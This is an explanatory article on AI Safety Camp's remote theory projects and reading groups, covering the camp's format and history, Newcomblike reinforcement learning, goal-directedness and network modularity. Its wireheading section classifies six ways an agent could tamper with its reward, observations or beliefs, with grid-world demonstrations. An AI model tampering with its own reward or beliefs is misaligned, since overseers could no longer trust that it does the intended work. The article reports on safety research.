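# AI Safety Camp theory projects and online alignment reading groups

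## How the camp and the reading groups work

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time research programme in which small teams spend about three months on one project in AI safety. It began in 2018 as an in-person retreat and has run almost entirely online since 2020. Most of its projects today involve experiments on language models, software, policy or campaigning. A minority are theory projects, which are mainly meant to produce a definition, an argument or a theorem. Alongside the camp, volunteers and researchers have run online reading groups and courses on dense theoretical texts. Two recurring subjects are infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision in which an agent's beliefs are sets of probability distributions and it picks the option with the best worst case, and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised, uncomputable agent that weighs all computable environments by their simplicity.

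AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it, even when it is more capable than they are and they can no longer check everything it does. Much alignment research studies existing models. Agent foundations is more basic mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how they reason, choose and trust their successors. An agent here is anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. One typical question is whether a system that reliably achieves a goal must contain some model of its surroundings. Another is how an agent could have good reason to hand control to a smarter version of itself whose reasoning it cannot follow.

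Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant gave it that name in a 2018 series of essays. In the standard mathematical picture, an agent stands outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. It receives observations and chooses actions, but nothing in the environment can damage it. AIXI is the extreme case because it is uncomputable, so it cannot exist inside any of the computable worlds it considers. A real agent is smaller than its world, so its model of that world has to leave things out. Its actions can alter the hardware it runs on. If the world contains copies of the agent, or people who can predict it, it is unclear what "if I had chosen differently" means. The agent is also made of parts, some of which may end up working towards goals of their own.

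Few people worked on such questions when the camp began, and those who wanted to start had little help. The founding proposal of early 2018, AI Safety Camp's *AI Safety Research Camp*, attributed this to a shortage of experts available to train or organise newcomers. The organisers' biographies show how scattered the newcomers were. Linda Linsefors had a doctorate in theoretical physics from Grenoble, worked in Umeå in Sweden and had studied AI safety online for about a year. Nandi Schoots, a pure mathematician by training, was a data scientist in the Netherlands. AI Safety Camp wrote after its first edition that the project started when Linsefors went looking for people to work with. The field has since grown more than its geography has changed. The best-known full-time programmes in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of ways into the field, are in Berkeley,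 London and Cambridge.

### An edition, step by step

AI Safety Camp's current procedure starts with project leads, who submit proposals. For the 11th edition, which ran from January to April 2026, the deadline was 28 September 2025. Leads of research projects needed some research experience, and a year of a PhD, an internship at a safety organisation or an earlier programme of this kind was enough. They could propose someone else's idea if they understood it and cited its source. The camp's proposal template asks for a plan, a backup plan, the most and least ambitious versions of the project, and a statement of what the project will produce. Teams normally have three to five people, including the lead.

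Three weeks of revision followed. The organisers promised at least one call to every lead who applied on time. They commented on the draft and judged only the revised version. They wanted to know how the project's success would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do the work in three months, what harm the project might do, and whether the lead had the skill and time to finish it. They turn down any project they expect to advance AI capabilities more than safety.

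This form's question about output is awkward for theory projects, because a team looking for the right definition of something cannot say in September what it will have found by April. The founders anticipated this in their 2018 proposal, where they expected most projects to be tractable in a short time "rather than conceptually complex or open-ended", and acknowledged that this favoured projects extending earlier work. They accepted this drawback because the camp was partly meant to train people who would take on riskier research later.

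AI Safety Camp posted the accepted proposals on its website on 1 November, a week later than originally planned, and applicants had until 23 November to apply. According to the camp's *11th edition* page, they could choose among 27 public projects or send one general application for all of them. Project leads then had until 21 December to pick their own teams. Leads have chosen their teams since the 8th edition, when an organiser told an applicant that the camp left the final decision to each lead. In the 9th edition, the camp helped review applications only for projects that received an overwhelming number.

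After an opening weekend, work ran for fourteen weeks, from 12 January to 19 April. Each team met weekly and otherwise set its own schedule, and every member had to work ten hours a week on the project. At 140 hours each, a team of four had about 560 hours, roughly what one full-time researcher works in that time. Some earlier teams had less, because AI Safety Camp set the minimum at five hours a week for the 2024 edition. It also described the lead as a working member of the team who changes the plan if it fails, with a team coordinator to handle operations. The 11th edition was to close with final presentations in late April, probably at an online conference. The organisers advise teams not to commit at the start to anything beyond that date, but encourage those that work well together to continue.

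### From retreats to online teams

The first camp took place in a hostel on Gran Canaria in April 2018. Twenty people in five teams spent ten days there after about six weeks of preparation online. Agent foundations was first on the list of topics. In their proposal, the founders wrote that people could explore remotely and at their own pace, but that finishing a project took intensive communication, which was easier face to face. Camps near Prague and in Madrid followed the same pattern.

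The fourth camp was due to meet in Toronto in May 2020. *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar*, a running list of events in the field, records that the organisers cancelled the in-person event during the COVID-19 pandemic and tried to arrange a virtual camp instead. The online format therefore began as an emergency measure, without the in-person meeting that the founders had thought necessary for finishing the work. Every later edition has been online except the 7th, a small invitation-only retreat near Prague in October 2022. The table gives AI Safety Camp's own figures for its first ten editions. From the 8th on, the number of people excludes the leads.

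| Edition | Dates | Place | People | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2018 | Gran Canaria | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | October 2018 | near Prague | 27 | 10 |
| 3 | April–May 2019 | Madrid | 28 | 9 |
| 4 | May 2020 | online | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | January–May 2021 | online | 22 | 12 |
| 6 | January–June 2022 | online | 45 | 13 |
| 7 | October 2022 | near Prague | 11 | 3 |
| 8 | January–June 2023 | online | 65 | 16 |
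| 9 | January–April 2024 | online | 122 | 29 |
| 10 | January–April 2025 | online | 156 | 31 |

The same file has limited evidence on how moving online affected contact between participants. From the 4th edition on, participants used a five-point scale on feedback forms to rate how likely they were to turn to a teammate for help, and how likely they were to turn to someone on another team. The figure for teammates stayed between 4.0 and 4.3 through the 9th edition, while the figure for other teams fell from 3.28 in 2020 to 2.50 in 2023 and 2024. There is no in-person baseline, and in the larger editions well under half of the participants filled in the form. Still, the decline is consistent with the online format, in which small teams work in parallel and a theorist gets three or four close colleagues but few contacts beyond them.

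The organisers also kept changing who chose the topics. On Gran Canaria the participants proposed ideas and then sorted themselves into teams around the popular ones. The organisers had admitted people on condition that they found a team, and later recognised that this had left everyone uncertain. They were also unsure whether to settle the people, the teams or the topics first. In the early online camps, according to AI Safety Camp, new collaborators still discussed and decided on a proposal together. Mentors picked the topics for the 6th edition. Since the 8th, in 2023, each project has come from someone who then recruits people to work on it. This person was first called the research lead and is now called the project lead. AI Safety Camp later wrote that it had "converged" on this format after a good deal of iteration.

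The change matters for theory because newcomers to agent foundations rarely know which open problems are both worth solving and small enough for a camp project, and under the old system they had to find one in the first weeks. A lead with a standing research agenda can supply the problem and can return the next year to recruit again. At least nine of the 31 leads in the 10th edition had been through the camp before. The drawback is that a project now depends heavily on one person's judgement and stamina.

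Under the new arrangement, applications to lead a project rose from 22 in 2023 to 51 in 2025, and applications to join a team rose from 219 to 418. Leads still invited 173 of those 418 applicants, about 41%, whereas cleverhack, citing a roadmap from May 2026, puts acceptance at part-time remote programmes closer to 20%.

### Organisers, pay and the 12th edition

Volunteers in several countries ran the first camp over video calls. Most were exhausted by the end, and some participants took over the second camp. Only Remmelt Ellen was involved in all of the first ten editions, as an organiser of nine and an adviser to the other. In its plan for the 11th, AI Safety Camp split the work by subject. Ellen coordinates projects that aim to stop or pause AI development, and Robert Kralisch coordinates conceptual and technical research, which includes theory proposals. Linsefors moved to an advisory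 role.

The organisers draw modest salaries when donations allow. AI Safety Camp later told donors that they had no income from running the 9th edition. Participants have sometimes received stipends, but there was no money for stipends when the call for leads went out for the 11th edition. The organisers said that a late grant would cover stipends only for people living in low-income countries. A typical lead therefore works ten hours a week unpaid, alongside a job or a degree.

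AI Safety Camp is still running in late 2026. As of 4 November, cleverhack's map listed applications to join teams as opening on 13 November and closing on 29 November. If the rest of the calendar follows last year's, project leads are now choosing their teams for a January 2027 start. The camp had been raising money for this edition, its 12th, since the previous winter. The budget covers organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. The organisers also plan to check each proposal's research assumptions more rigorously, and want to incubate projects on neglected work, especially on slowing AI development.

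It is hard to say whether that leaves more or less room for theory, which already makes up a small share of the projects. Judging by the summaries AI Safety Camp published for its 11th edition, about four projects aimed mainly at an argument or a formal result. The others included a video channel, a values protocol for AI agents and many experiments on language models. But the organisers do not insist on one view of the problem. Their website lists positions from "aligning an AI is not too hard" to "aligning a fully autonomous one is impossible", and they ask only that each project have a plausible route to impact under some reasonable assumptions, so unfashionable theory can qualify.

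### Four remote formats

AISC teams are one of four remote formats in which people have studied this theory or tried to extend it. The formats differ mainly in what they require of participants.

Joining a project team takes the most commitment. A lead has to accept you, you have to work a fixed number of hours for months, and the team has to produce something new by the end. In a group of four, everyone notices if one person stops attending.

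In an open discussion group, by contrast, someone announces a text and a time, and whoever is interested joins the call. Nobody has to apply, and people who haven't done the reading can still listen. Starting or leaving such a group takes almost no effort.

In a facilitated course, a cohort follows a set syllabus over a set number of weeks, and a facilitator leads the discussion. Participants are expected to do the reading and attend, but not to produce original work. The camp's founders separated study from original work in the same way. They expected RAISE, an online AI safety course then in development, to teach the foundations, and saw a camp with no teachers as the natural next step for people who had finished it.

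A textbook group works through a mathematical text in order, and its members solve exercises between meetings. The weekly workload can approach that of a project team, though the problems usually have known answers. Members who cannot do the exercises find out at once, as they might not in a discussion, and they often leave that week.

Whether the camp and the reading groups helped a scattered field depends on whether people stayed engaged and what they produced. Over ten editions, AISC counts about 134 teams and about 400 people, of whom about 39 attended more than once. It recorded five cancelled projects in the 9th edition. These figures exclude people who left the camp and continued elsewhere. For project teams, output is easier to check than engagement because others can read a proof or a paper. A reading group's only result may be that its members understand the subject better, which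 is its purpose.

Both questions also depend on a programme's counterfactual effect, the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without it. Self-selection makes this hard to measure. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an outside assessment, describes the typical participant as someone who had already spent a year or three thinking about alignment and wanted to try something more serious. People like that might well have kept going on their own.

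## The early theory teams, 2018 to 2020: Newcomblike learning, wireheading and goal-directedness

Two theory teams from the camp's first three editions, which met in person, finished papers that can serve as a baseline for later remote work. One team, on Gran Canaria in 2018, studied Newcomblike learning, in which an agent learns in an environment that can predict its actions. The other, in Spain in 2019, classified forms of wireheading, the ways an agent could tamper with its own reward. In 2020, a team in the first online edition tried to define goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal, and published its work as blog posts.

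### Learning when the world can predict you

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought the highest rewards. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The standard theory assumes that what happens next depends on the situation and the action, but not on the policy that produced the action.

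That assumption fails when others know how the agent tends to behave. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car that picks careful or aggressive driving at random each day. Other drivers cannot tell which it has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and the results will probably favour careful driving. But if cars of this type are common and always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of them, which makes careful driving slower and less safe.

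The team called such a setting a Newcomblike decision process. Like the standard model, it has states, actions, a rule for moving between states and a rule for rewards, but both rules can also depend on the agent's whole policy. The name comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You are shown a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. Someone who can predict your choice has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expects you to take only that one, and nothing if he expects you to take both.

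Bell and colleagues used smaller payoffs. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent one always adds 5. They assumed that the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how any random choice will turn out, so the opaque box is full with probability p, the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box then yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 10p + 5. Taking both is therefore better by 5 under any given policy. But the agent's average payoff across both choices is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is always to take one box.

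The paper's central idea is ratifiability, a term from philosophical decision theory. A policy is ratifiable if every action it might select has the highest expected reward available, given that the agent is following that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. It earns a reward of 5, half of what the best policy earns.

The team studied value-based agents, which keep a running estimate of each action's reward and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no other action would bring a higher reward while the agent follows that policy. If another action did, an agent that kept occasionally trying every action would discover this and change its policy. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent can therefore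 never converge to the best policy.

This depends on the agent continuing to explore. If it stops trying some actions, its estimates for them can stay wrong, and the theorem guarantees only that the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets that weaker condition, including always taking one box.

Ratifiable policies are not always bad. In Death in Damascus, a problem from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death has predicted your policy and gone to the city where he expects you to be tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you get 10 for avoiding him and 0 for meeting him. Here, too, he can predict your probabilities but not the result of your coin toss. Bell and colleagues' version has these payoffs:

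| Probability of staying in Damascus | Average reward for staying | Average reward for fleeing | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At any probability other than one half, one city is better than the other, so the agent has a reason to change. The even split is the only ratifiable policy, and it is also the best one. A common type of learner, the "epsilon-greedy" agent, cannot reach it, because it takes whichever action currently looks best, apart from a small and shrinking share of random experiments. If it mostly stays in Damascus, its estimate for Damascus falls until Aleppo looks better. It then mostly flees to Aleppo until that estimate falls too, and it keeps switching without ever settling.

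A "softmax" agent can do better, because it gives actions with similar estimates similar probabilities. Its temperature setting starts high, making its choices nearly random, and falls over time. The team tested it on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy in this version, and the only ratifiable one, is to flee with probability two thirds. In simulations of 5,000 steps, with at least 20,000 runs at each cooling speed, the agent reliably found this policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

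Bell and colleagues proved that every Newcomblike process has a ratifiable policy if its rules vary continuously with the policy, but they also showed that a slow-cooling softmax agent may not learn one. In their three-action example, the Repellor Problem, the only ratifiable policy is an even three-way split, and the agent almost surely never converges to it because learning pushes its policy away whenever it gets close. They suspected the same of a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays with the agent's own probabilities, where losing is penalized ten times as much as winning is rewarded. Their simulations supported this, but they could not prove it.

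They also asked what share of the time such agents spend on each action if they never settle on a policy. For problems with a single state, they proved that if those shares converge, all the actions the agent keeps taking must be equally good when taken exclusively. Both cities in Death in Damascus meet this condition, since always going to either one earns 0.

Some of this has close parallels in game theory. As the team pointed out, Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that a similar learning method, fictitious play, can fail to converge, and later work showed that if it does converge, it converges to an equilibrium. The Newcomblike model covers more cases because the other parties need not respond rationally. However, the results apply only to simple value-based learners, and the examples are tiny. Bell and colleagues suggested that learning the value of entire policies instead of single actions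 might avoid the whole problem, but they did not know how practical this would be.

A few weeks after the 2018 camp, AI Safety Camp reported that the team, then called Safe AF, was writing up its results. The organisers date publication of a first version of the paper to December 2020. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper for 2021 and chose it for a spotlight presentation, more than three and a half years after the team's ten days together on Gran Canaria. Even this in-person team therefore did much of its work at a distance. By 2021, James Bell was at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Caspar Oesterheld at Duke University and Joar Skalse at Oxford, while Linda Linsefors, the camp's co-founder, was working independently.

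Oesterheld had written about learning in Newcomb's problem in 2018, and he then analysed which decision theory an agent follows when it tries to maximise an overseer's score (Oesterheld, 2019). Linsefors kept running camps, and LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page lists her call for applications to the 2024 edition.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the team's results as a reason to evaluate policies directly, and describes an agent built for simple Newcomb-like problems. The paper's code is in Project-Newcomb, a repository belonging to a team from SPAR, another part-time research programme. One of that team's starting points was a question from the first camp, eight years earlier.

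### Six ways to tamper with a reward

The 2019 team began with the fact that reward is physical. In a 1950s experiment, researchers put electrodes into rats' brains and stimulated "reward" directly. In the AI version, called wireheading, an agent corrupts its own workings to get the maximum reward without doing what its designer wanted.

AIXI cannot alter the machinery that delivers its reward, because it stands outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes how much this separation leaves out, but there was no complete theory of embedded agents to replace it. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) takes a more modest approach, starting from AIXI and moving parts of the agent into the environment, a few at a time, to see what the agent could then tamper with.

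They drew each version as a causal diagram, with a node for each part and arrows showing which parts affect which others. The designer intends the agent's actions to change the state of the world. An arrow from an action to any other part is an opportunity to tamper, and the agent has a reason to take it only if that part affects the reward. They identified six targets for tampering this way. The examples below follow the paper's, which involve a cleaning robot and a simulated agent looking for gold.

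| What the agent changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | A cleaning robot finds where its memory stores the reward and writes in the highest value. |
| Reward function | The gold-seeking agent rewrites its scoring rule so that every situation earns the maximum. |
| Observation signal | The agent replaces the data coming from its sensors, so that it always seems to be surrounded by gold. |
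| Observation function | The agent changes the routine that turns the world into observations, so that every square registers as gold. |
| Belief | The cleaning robot edits its stored belief about the room to say that everything is in order. |
| Belief update | The robot replaces the routine that revises its beliefs with one that always concludes that the room is in order. |

How an agent calculates reward determines which of these it has reason to attempt. In the usual description of AIXI, the reward comes directly from the environment, so the agent would gain nothing from false observations. A real robot would gain from them because it has to work out its reward from what it senses. For example, a robot that loses points for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes.

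The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2012 to fix this by rewarding the agent according to its model of the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that closes its eyes still believes the dirt is there. Majha and colleagues objected that an agent able to inspect and change its own memory could edit the beliefs stored there. They were unsure whether an agent that updated its beliefs perfectly would have any reason to interfere with the process.

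The team extended John Aslanides's *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of AIXI-like agents in small grid worlds. The original already included one wireheading demonstration, in which stepping on a particular blue tile sets every later reward to about 10^16, far more than the agent could earn by playing normally. The team added versions in which the tile changed the reward function, the observation signal or the observation function. The agent stepped on the tile in all four cases, although agents with too little planning ability sometimes failed to find this option.

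These are illustrations more than tests. An agent built to maximise reward will step on a tile that offers an enormous reward if it can plan that far ahead, and both papers say wireheading is almost by definition the sensible choice for such an agent. The team did not simulate the two cases involving beliefs, which were more doubtful.

The paper also attempted a general definition of wireheading. It compares the policies open to an agent that can affect only the state of the world with those open to one that can also affect its own parts. The agent is "wirehead-vulnerable" if the two sets differ in every environment where the comparison is not trivial, and "strongly" so if they have no policy in common. The team proved nothing further from these definitions and did not know how to tell the two kinds of agent apart in practice. They acknowledged that the definition could count useful changes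 as wireheading, such as an agent improving a poorly designed sensor.

This team was much faster: the third camp took place in April and May 2019 in Ávila, near Madrid, and Majha and colleagues posted their paper on 21 June, acknowledging that they had done most of the work at the camp. They published it in the proceedings of an AI safety workshop held in Macao that August, and dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists it among the poster papers. Davide Zagami gave his affiliation as RAISE, the online safety course. Sayan Sarkar had already been on a team at the second camp. The organisers recorded no later work by the three together.

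Established researchers were working on the same problem. In August 2019, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues released *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which also used causal diagrams to study how agents might bypass their objectives. They kept revising the paper until 2021. Tom Everitt had commented on the camp team's proposal, and the team's diagrams built on his earlier work. The newcomers had clearly found a question of current interest to the field, but researchers with more time and experience would have studied reward tampering without them.

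The team's classification does not match later usage, though its distinctions have lasted better than its terms. Majha and colleagues conjectured that all misalignment is either wireheading or specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward function without altering it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) instead treats wireheading as the kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how its reward is measured. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, uses the word only for direct tampering with the reward signal, which was just one of the team's six types, and has separate names for tampering with the reward function and with its inputs.

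### What counts as pursuing a goal

The 2020 team consisted of Adam Shimi, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang. Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous assume that it will pursue some goal persistently, even as circumstances change. Some researchers hoped to avoid the danger by building less goal-directed systems, but neither they nor the people making those arguments had a precise account of goal-directedness.

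Decision theorists usually represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had pointed out that this definition is too permissive, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, if a function assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches that a twitching machine makes and 0 to everything else, the machine maximises it perfectly. Saying that a system pursues a goal in this sense therefore does not explain its behaviour.

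Shimi began collecting the team's first posts in *Toying With Goal-Directedness* (2020) on 11 June 2020, soon after the camp. He wrote five of the six and Campolo wrote the other. Shimi described them as unpolished and closer to each author's views than to a group consensus. Shimi, Collman and Campolo continued the work after the camp, and a second series opened on 9 November with Shimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020). Its main result was a literature review by the three of them.

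The review did not offer a definition. It collected what other people had written about goal-directedness and drew out five tests for any future definition:

- Goals must be a narrower class than all possible utility functions, or something else entirely, such as conditions stated in the system's own concepts.
- The more goal-directed a system is, the better its goal should predict its behaviour compared with a mechanical description. You may not be able to guess the next move of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but you can expect it to win.
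- A more goal-directed system should adapt better when its environment changes.
- It should take account of consequences further into the future. The team noted that this requirement came almost entirely from writing about AI alignment.
- It should pursue its goal more efficiently, though it need not be very good at reaching it. A weak chess player is still trying to win.

They then applied the tests to existing proposals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" treats a system as having beliefs and desires whenever this is the best way to predict it. It did well on most of the tests, but it gives no exact standard for "best", and people readily see intentions where there are none. In the 1960s, for example, users became attached to ELIZA, a chatbot that mostly rephrased their own sentences. The team thought the idea was promising if someone could make it exact, for instance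 by asking whether a utility function describes a system's behaviour more efficiently than a mechanical account does.

Their other favourite was a definition by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a prior ζ (a set of initial beliefs) and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well by them satisfies

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

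K is the length of the shortest program that produces something. D measures how far the beliefs ζ are from a standard starting point, ζ₀, which favours simple worlds. Any program that matches the system's performance must be at least g bits longer than a description of the system's goal and beliefs. This solves the problem of the twitching machine, whose g is close to zero because a utility function that lists all its twitches is about as long as the program that produces them. However, the definition did not address long-term consequences, and the team found it too terse to judge fully.

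Shimi next tried to turn the tests into formulas. He treated a goal as a set of target states for each environment, and scored it with four numbers between 0 and 1 that measured how complex the goal was, how often the system reached it in different environments, how quickly it did so compared with the best possible policy, and how well the goal explained the system's actions. He called these numbers "sufficient statistics", meaning they contained all the information relevant to whether a system is goal-directed.

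A commenter objected that he had not shown this, and that the formulas were arbitrary. The explanation score, for example, divided the shortfall in an action's value by the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 10 and the system takes one worth 8, the shortfall is 20%. Adding 90 to both values does not change what the goal favours, but it reduces the shortfall to 2%. Shimi conceded that he had no proof the numbers were sufficient, but thought they gave people something definite to argue about.

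Other critics questioned the method. After reading a draft of the review, Shah had told the team that he wanted a definition in order to understand the risk from AI, and that one based on what people mean by goals might reveal little about it. Another reader suggested looking directly for a definition that made the arguments about risk work, and rejecting the arguments if none existed. Shimi replied that it would be extremely hard to prove that no definition could work. If the team could make the ordinary idea of goals precise and the arguments failed under it, he would take that as strong evidence against the arguments. This assumes that the ordinary idea is close to the one that matters for safety, and the team never got far enough to test that assumption.

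The work stopped without producing a definition. In a later post, Shimi wrote that he had published many confused ideas about goals and behaviour over the previous year, though he still expected progress. The review is still a useful guide to the debate, and LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* page lists it first among its posts on the subject.

Professional researchers later produced the kind of formal measure the team had been looking for. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures roughly how much better you can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it is optimising a particular utility function. It also links earlier work on the question to Dennett, whose approach the team had favoured. But the question is still open. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure can be objective, because it shows only how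 well a chosen formal model fits the system.

The camp may have made little difference to how much Shimi wrote. Remmelt Ellen, its long-time organiser, said that Shimi was already focused on goal-directedness before he applied and would probably have produced a similar number of posts anyway. This is one organiser's opinion, but it goes against the camp's interest. It doesn't settle whether Collman and Campolo would have worked on the subject without the team, or whether Shimi would have written the review without them. Shimi stayed involved with the camp and announced applications for the 2022 edition.

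### In person and online

Three teams are too few to show that meeting in person produces papers and meeting online produces blog posts, and the teams also had different tasks. Bell and colleagues had a mathematical model they could prove theorems about. Majha and colleagues had existing diagrams and software to extend. The goal-directedness team was still looking for the right concept, and could easily have spent ten days together in a hostel without producing a paper.

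Participants in the early camps prepared online before meeting in person, so they could compare the two ways of working. After the second camp, 21 people rated the online preparation 3.33 out of 5 on average and the in-person research 4.48. One complained that doing mathematics over the internet was hard. Another thought that being in the same place had been vital for reaching a shared understanding, but less so for the actual work.

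The ratings probably exaggerate the difference. Teams were still choosing a question during preparation, and several people blamed vague topics or a lack of structure. The same participants rated the venue at 4.86, so their ratings may partly reflect how much they enjoyed a week in the country. Still, the comment about shared understanding fits what these theory teams needed most. The 2020 team's whole task was to agree on the problem, which a team must do before it can divide up a proof or a program.

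The Newcomblike and goal-directedness teams both continued after the camp, and each included someone who was already working on its subject, Oesterheld on the first and Shimi on the second. The Newcomblike team spent years finishing its paper after everyone had gone home. Three of the four members of the goal-directedness team continued for months, although the team had only worked online. The wireheading team did most of its work in person and has no recorded follow-up work, so meeting in person was not what kept a team going.

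## The 2022 team on why trained networks become modular

The alignment researcher John Wentworth was one of the mentors for the camp's 6th edition, in 2022. He had asked why evolution produces organisms with distinct parts, when genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution on a computer, usually produce neural networks in which everything connects to everything else. Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin, who had never done alignment research before, worked on the question. They wrote five posts, which McDougall collected in *Selection Theorems* (2022). The first two took about ten weeks of part-time work.

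A system is modular to the extent that you can divide it into parts whose components interact more with each other than with the rest of the system. The body, for example, has one organ to pump blood and another to digest food. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons and many parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. If trained networks are modular, researchers might be able to understand them one part at a time.

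The team also hoped that if an AI system kept its goals in a separate module from its knowledge of the world, people might be able to find that module and control it. They sketched a plan in which developers would freeze the goal module of a weak, well-behaved system and then train the rest to a much higher level. They doubted this would work and included it only to show why such basic research might matter.

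### Selection theorems

Wentworth's question was part of a research programme on selection theorems that he had proposed in 2021. A selection theorem describes the structure that a selection process, such as evolution or training, tends to produce. The best-known examples start from the fact that someone with inconsistent preferences can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that never does this acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. If evolution or a market weeds out agents that waste resources, the survivors should therefore look like utility maximisers. Linda Linsefors suggested that the Newcomblike team's paper from the first camp also counted as a selection theorem, since it showed which policies a learning process can settle on.

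Wentworth thought the existing theorems relied on assumptions that real agents, especially humans, do not satisfy. He wanted better theorems, and believed newcomers could help find them without first reading the whole alignment literature, which made the programme unusually suitable for a camp. Rohin Shah, who had criticised careless use of the older theorems, thought the programme could plausibly help people understand how AI systems will behave, though he was more excited about other work.

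Bushnaq came from fundamental physics and was already reading Wentworth closely. In a comment the month before the camp, he pointed out that one of Wentworth's formulas seemed to rate sharper peaks as broader, and said he hoped to join the camp to work on Wentworth's topics.

### Four explanations from biology

The team began by reviewing biologists' theories of modularity. The leading one was modularly varying goals. For example, temperature and terrain can change independently, so an organism that handles them with separate parts can adapt to a change in one without disturbing the part that handles the other.

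Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested this theory in 2005 by evolving tiny neural networks to recognise patterns on a "retina" four pixels wide and two high. When the goal was always to detect whether there was a pattern on both the left and the right, the networks evolved without clear modules. When the goal kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", they evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the modules' outputs. Only this final part had to change at each switch.

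The camp team could not reproduce the result. They varied the mutation rate, the population size and the method of selecting parents, and got non-modular networks whether or not the goal switched. Their replication was not exact, and they had set aside a second experiment from 2005 that used logic circuits. But they argued that an effect general enough to explain modularity in biology should not depend on such details.

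Another explanation is pressure to use few connections. A network limited to a few has to keep the most useful ones, and these may fall into clusters. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson used the same retina task but kept the goal fixed and penalised networks for each connection, and the networks still became modular. When the researchers later changed the goal once, from "and" to "or", the modular networks also adapted faster than the non-modular ones.

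The team accepted that connection costs matter but doubted that they explain everything. Connection costs are high in the brain, but they are not obviously a main factor in, for example, the signalling molecules of bacteria. Physical distance seemed a better explanation, because cells interact mostly with their neighbours. But neurons in a computer have no physical location, and Bushnaq pointed out that artificial networks are sometimes modular anyway.

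The other two theories had less support. According to one, specialisation produces modularity even in a stable environment, because a modular organism can improve one function without damaging others. The only evidence was one study of simulated gene networks. According to the other, evolution favours modularity directly when a task is nearly impossible without it. The team objected that the main experiment for this theory compared network designs the researchers had chosen themselves, so it did not show how evolution would find the modular one.

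The 2013 result suggested that the replication might have failed because switching repeatedly between the same two goals favours networks finely tuned to that one switch. Non-modular networks can be very good at this, but modular networks should have the advantage when the change is new. The team therefore proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with the same subtasks, so that no network would be given the same goal twice.

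They also tried to define a modular change of goal. By their definition, a change from one goal to another is modular if some network does well on the first, another does well on the second, and the two have identical parameters except within a single module. Modularity then helps because training has fewer dimensions to search after the change, only a tenth as many if the module contains a tenth of the parameters.

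A reader found a serious flaw in this definition. Large networks often need only a fraction of their parameters, say 10%. You could call that 10% the "module", rewrite it completely for each goal and leave the unused 90% alone. Every change of goal would then count as modular. Bushnaq agreed that this was a problem, and the team did not publish a corrected definition.

### Putting a number on modularity

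To test these theories, the team needed to measure how modular a network is. Biologists generally use the Q score from network theory, which compares the share of connections inside modules with the share expected by chance.

Take six nodes arranged in two triangles, with a single link joining one triangle to the other. There are seven links in all. If each triangle is a module, it contains 3/7 of the links, or about 0.43. The seven links have 14 ends, of which seven belong to each triangle, so chance alone would put about (7/14)², or 0.25, of the links inside it. Adding up the excess for both triangles gives

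Q = 2 × (0.43 − 0.25) ≈ 0.36.

If you swap an outer node of one triangle with an outer node of the other, each group contains only one link and Q falls to about −0.21. The network's modularity is the highest score of any division, adjusted for the scores of random networks.

This works well for diagrams, but the team thought it missed what matters in a neural network. Two strong connections can cancel each other out, and a connection to a neuron that never activates carries no signal, but both still affect the score. The result can also depend on how researchers turn parameters into link strengths. In early trials, the team found significant modularity in a network with one method and none in the same network with another.

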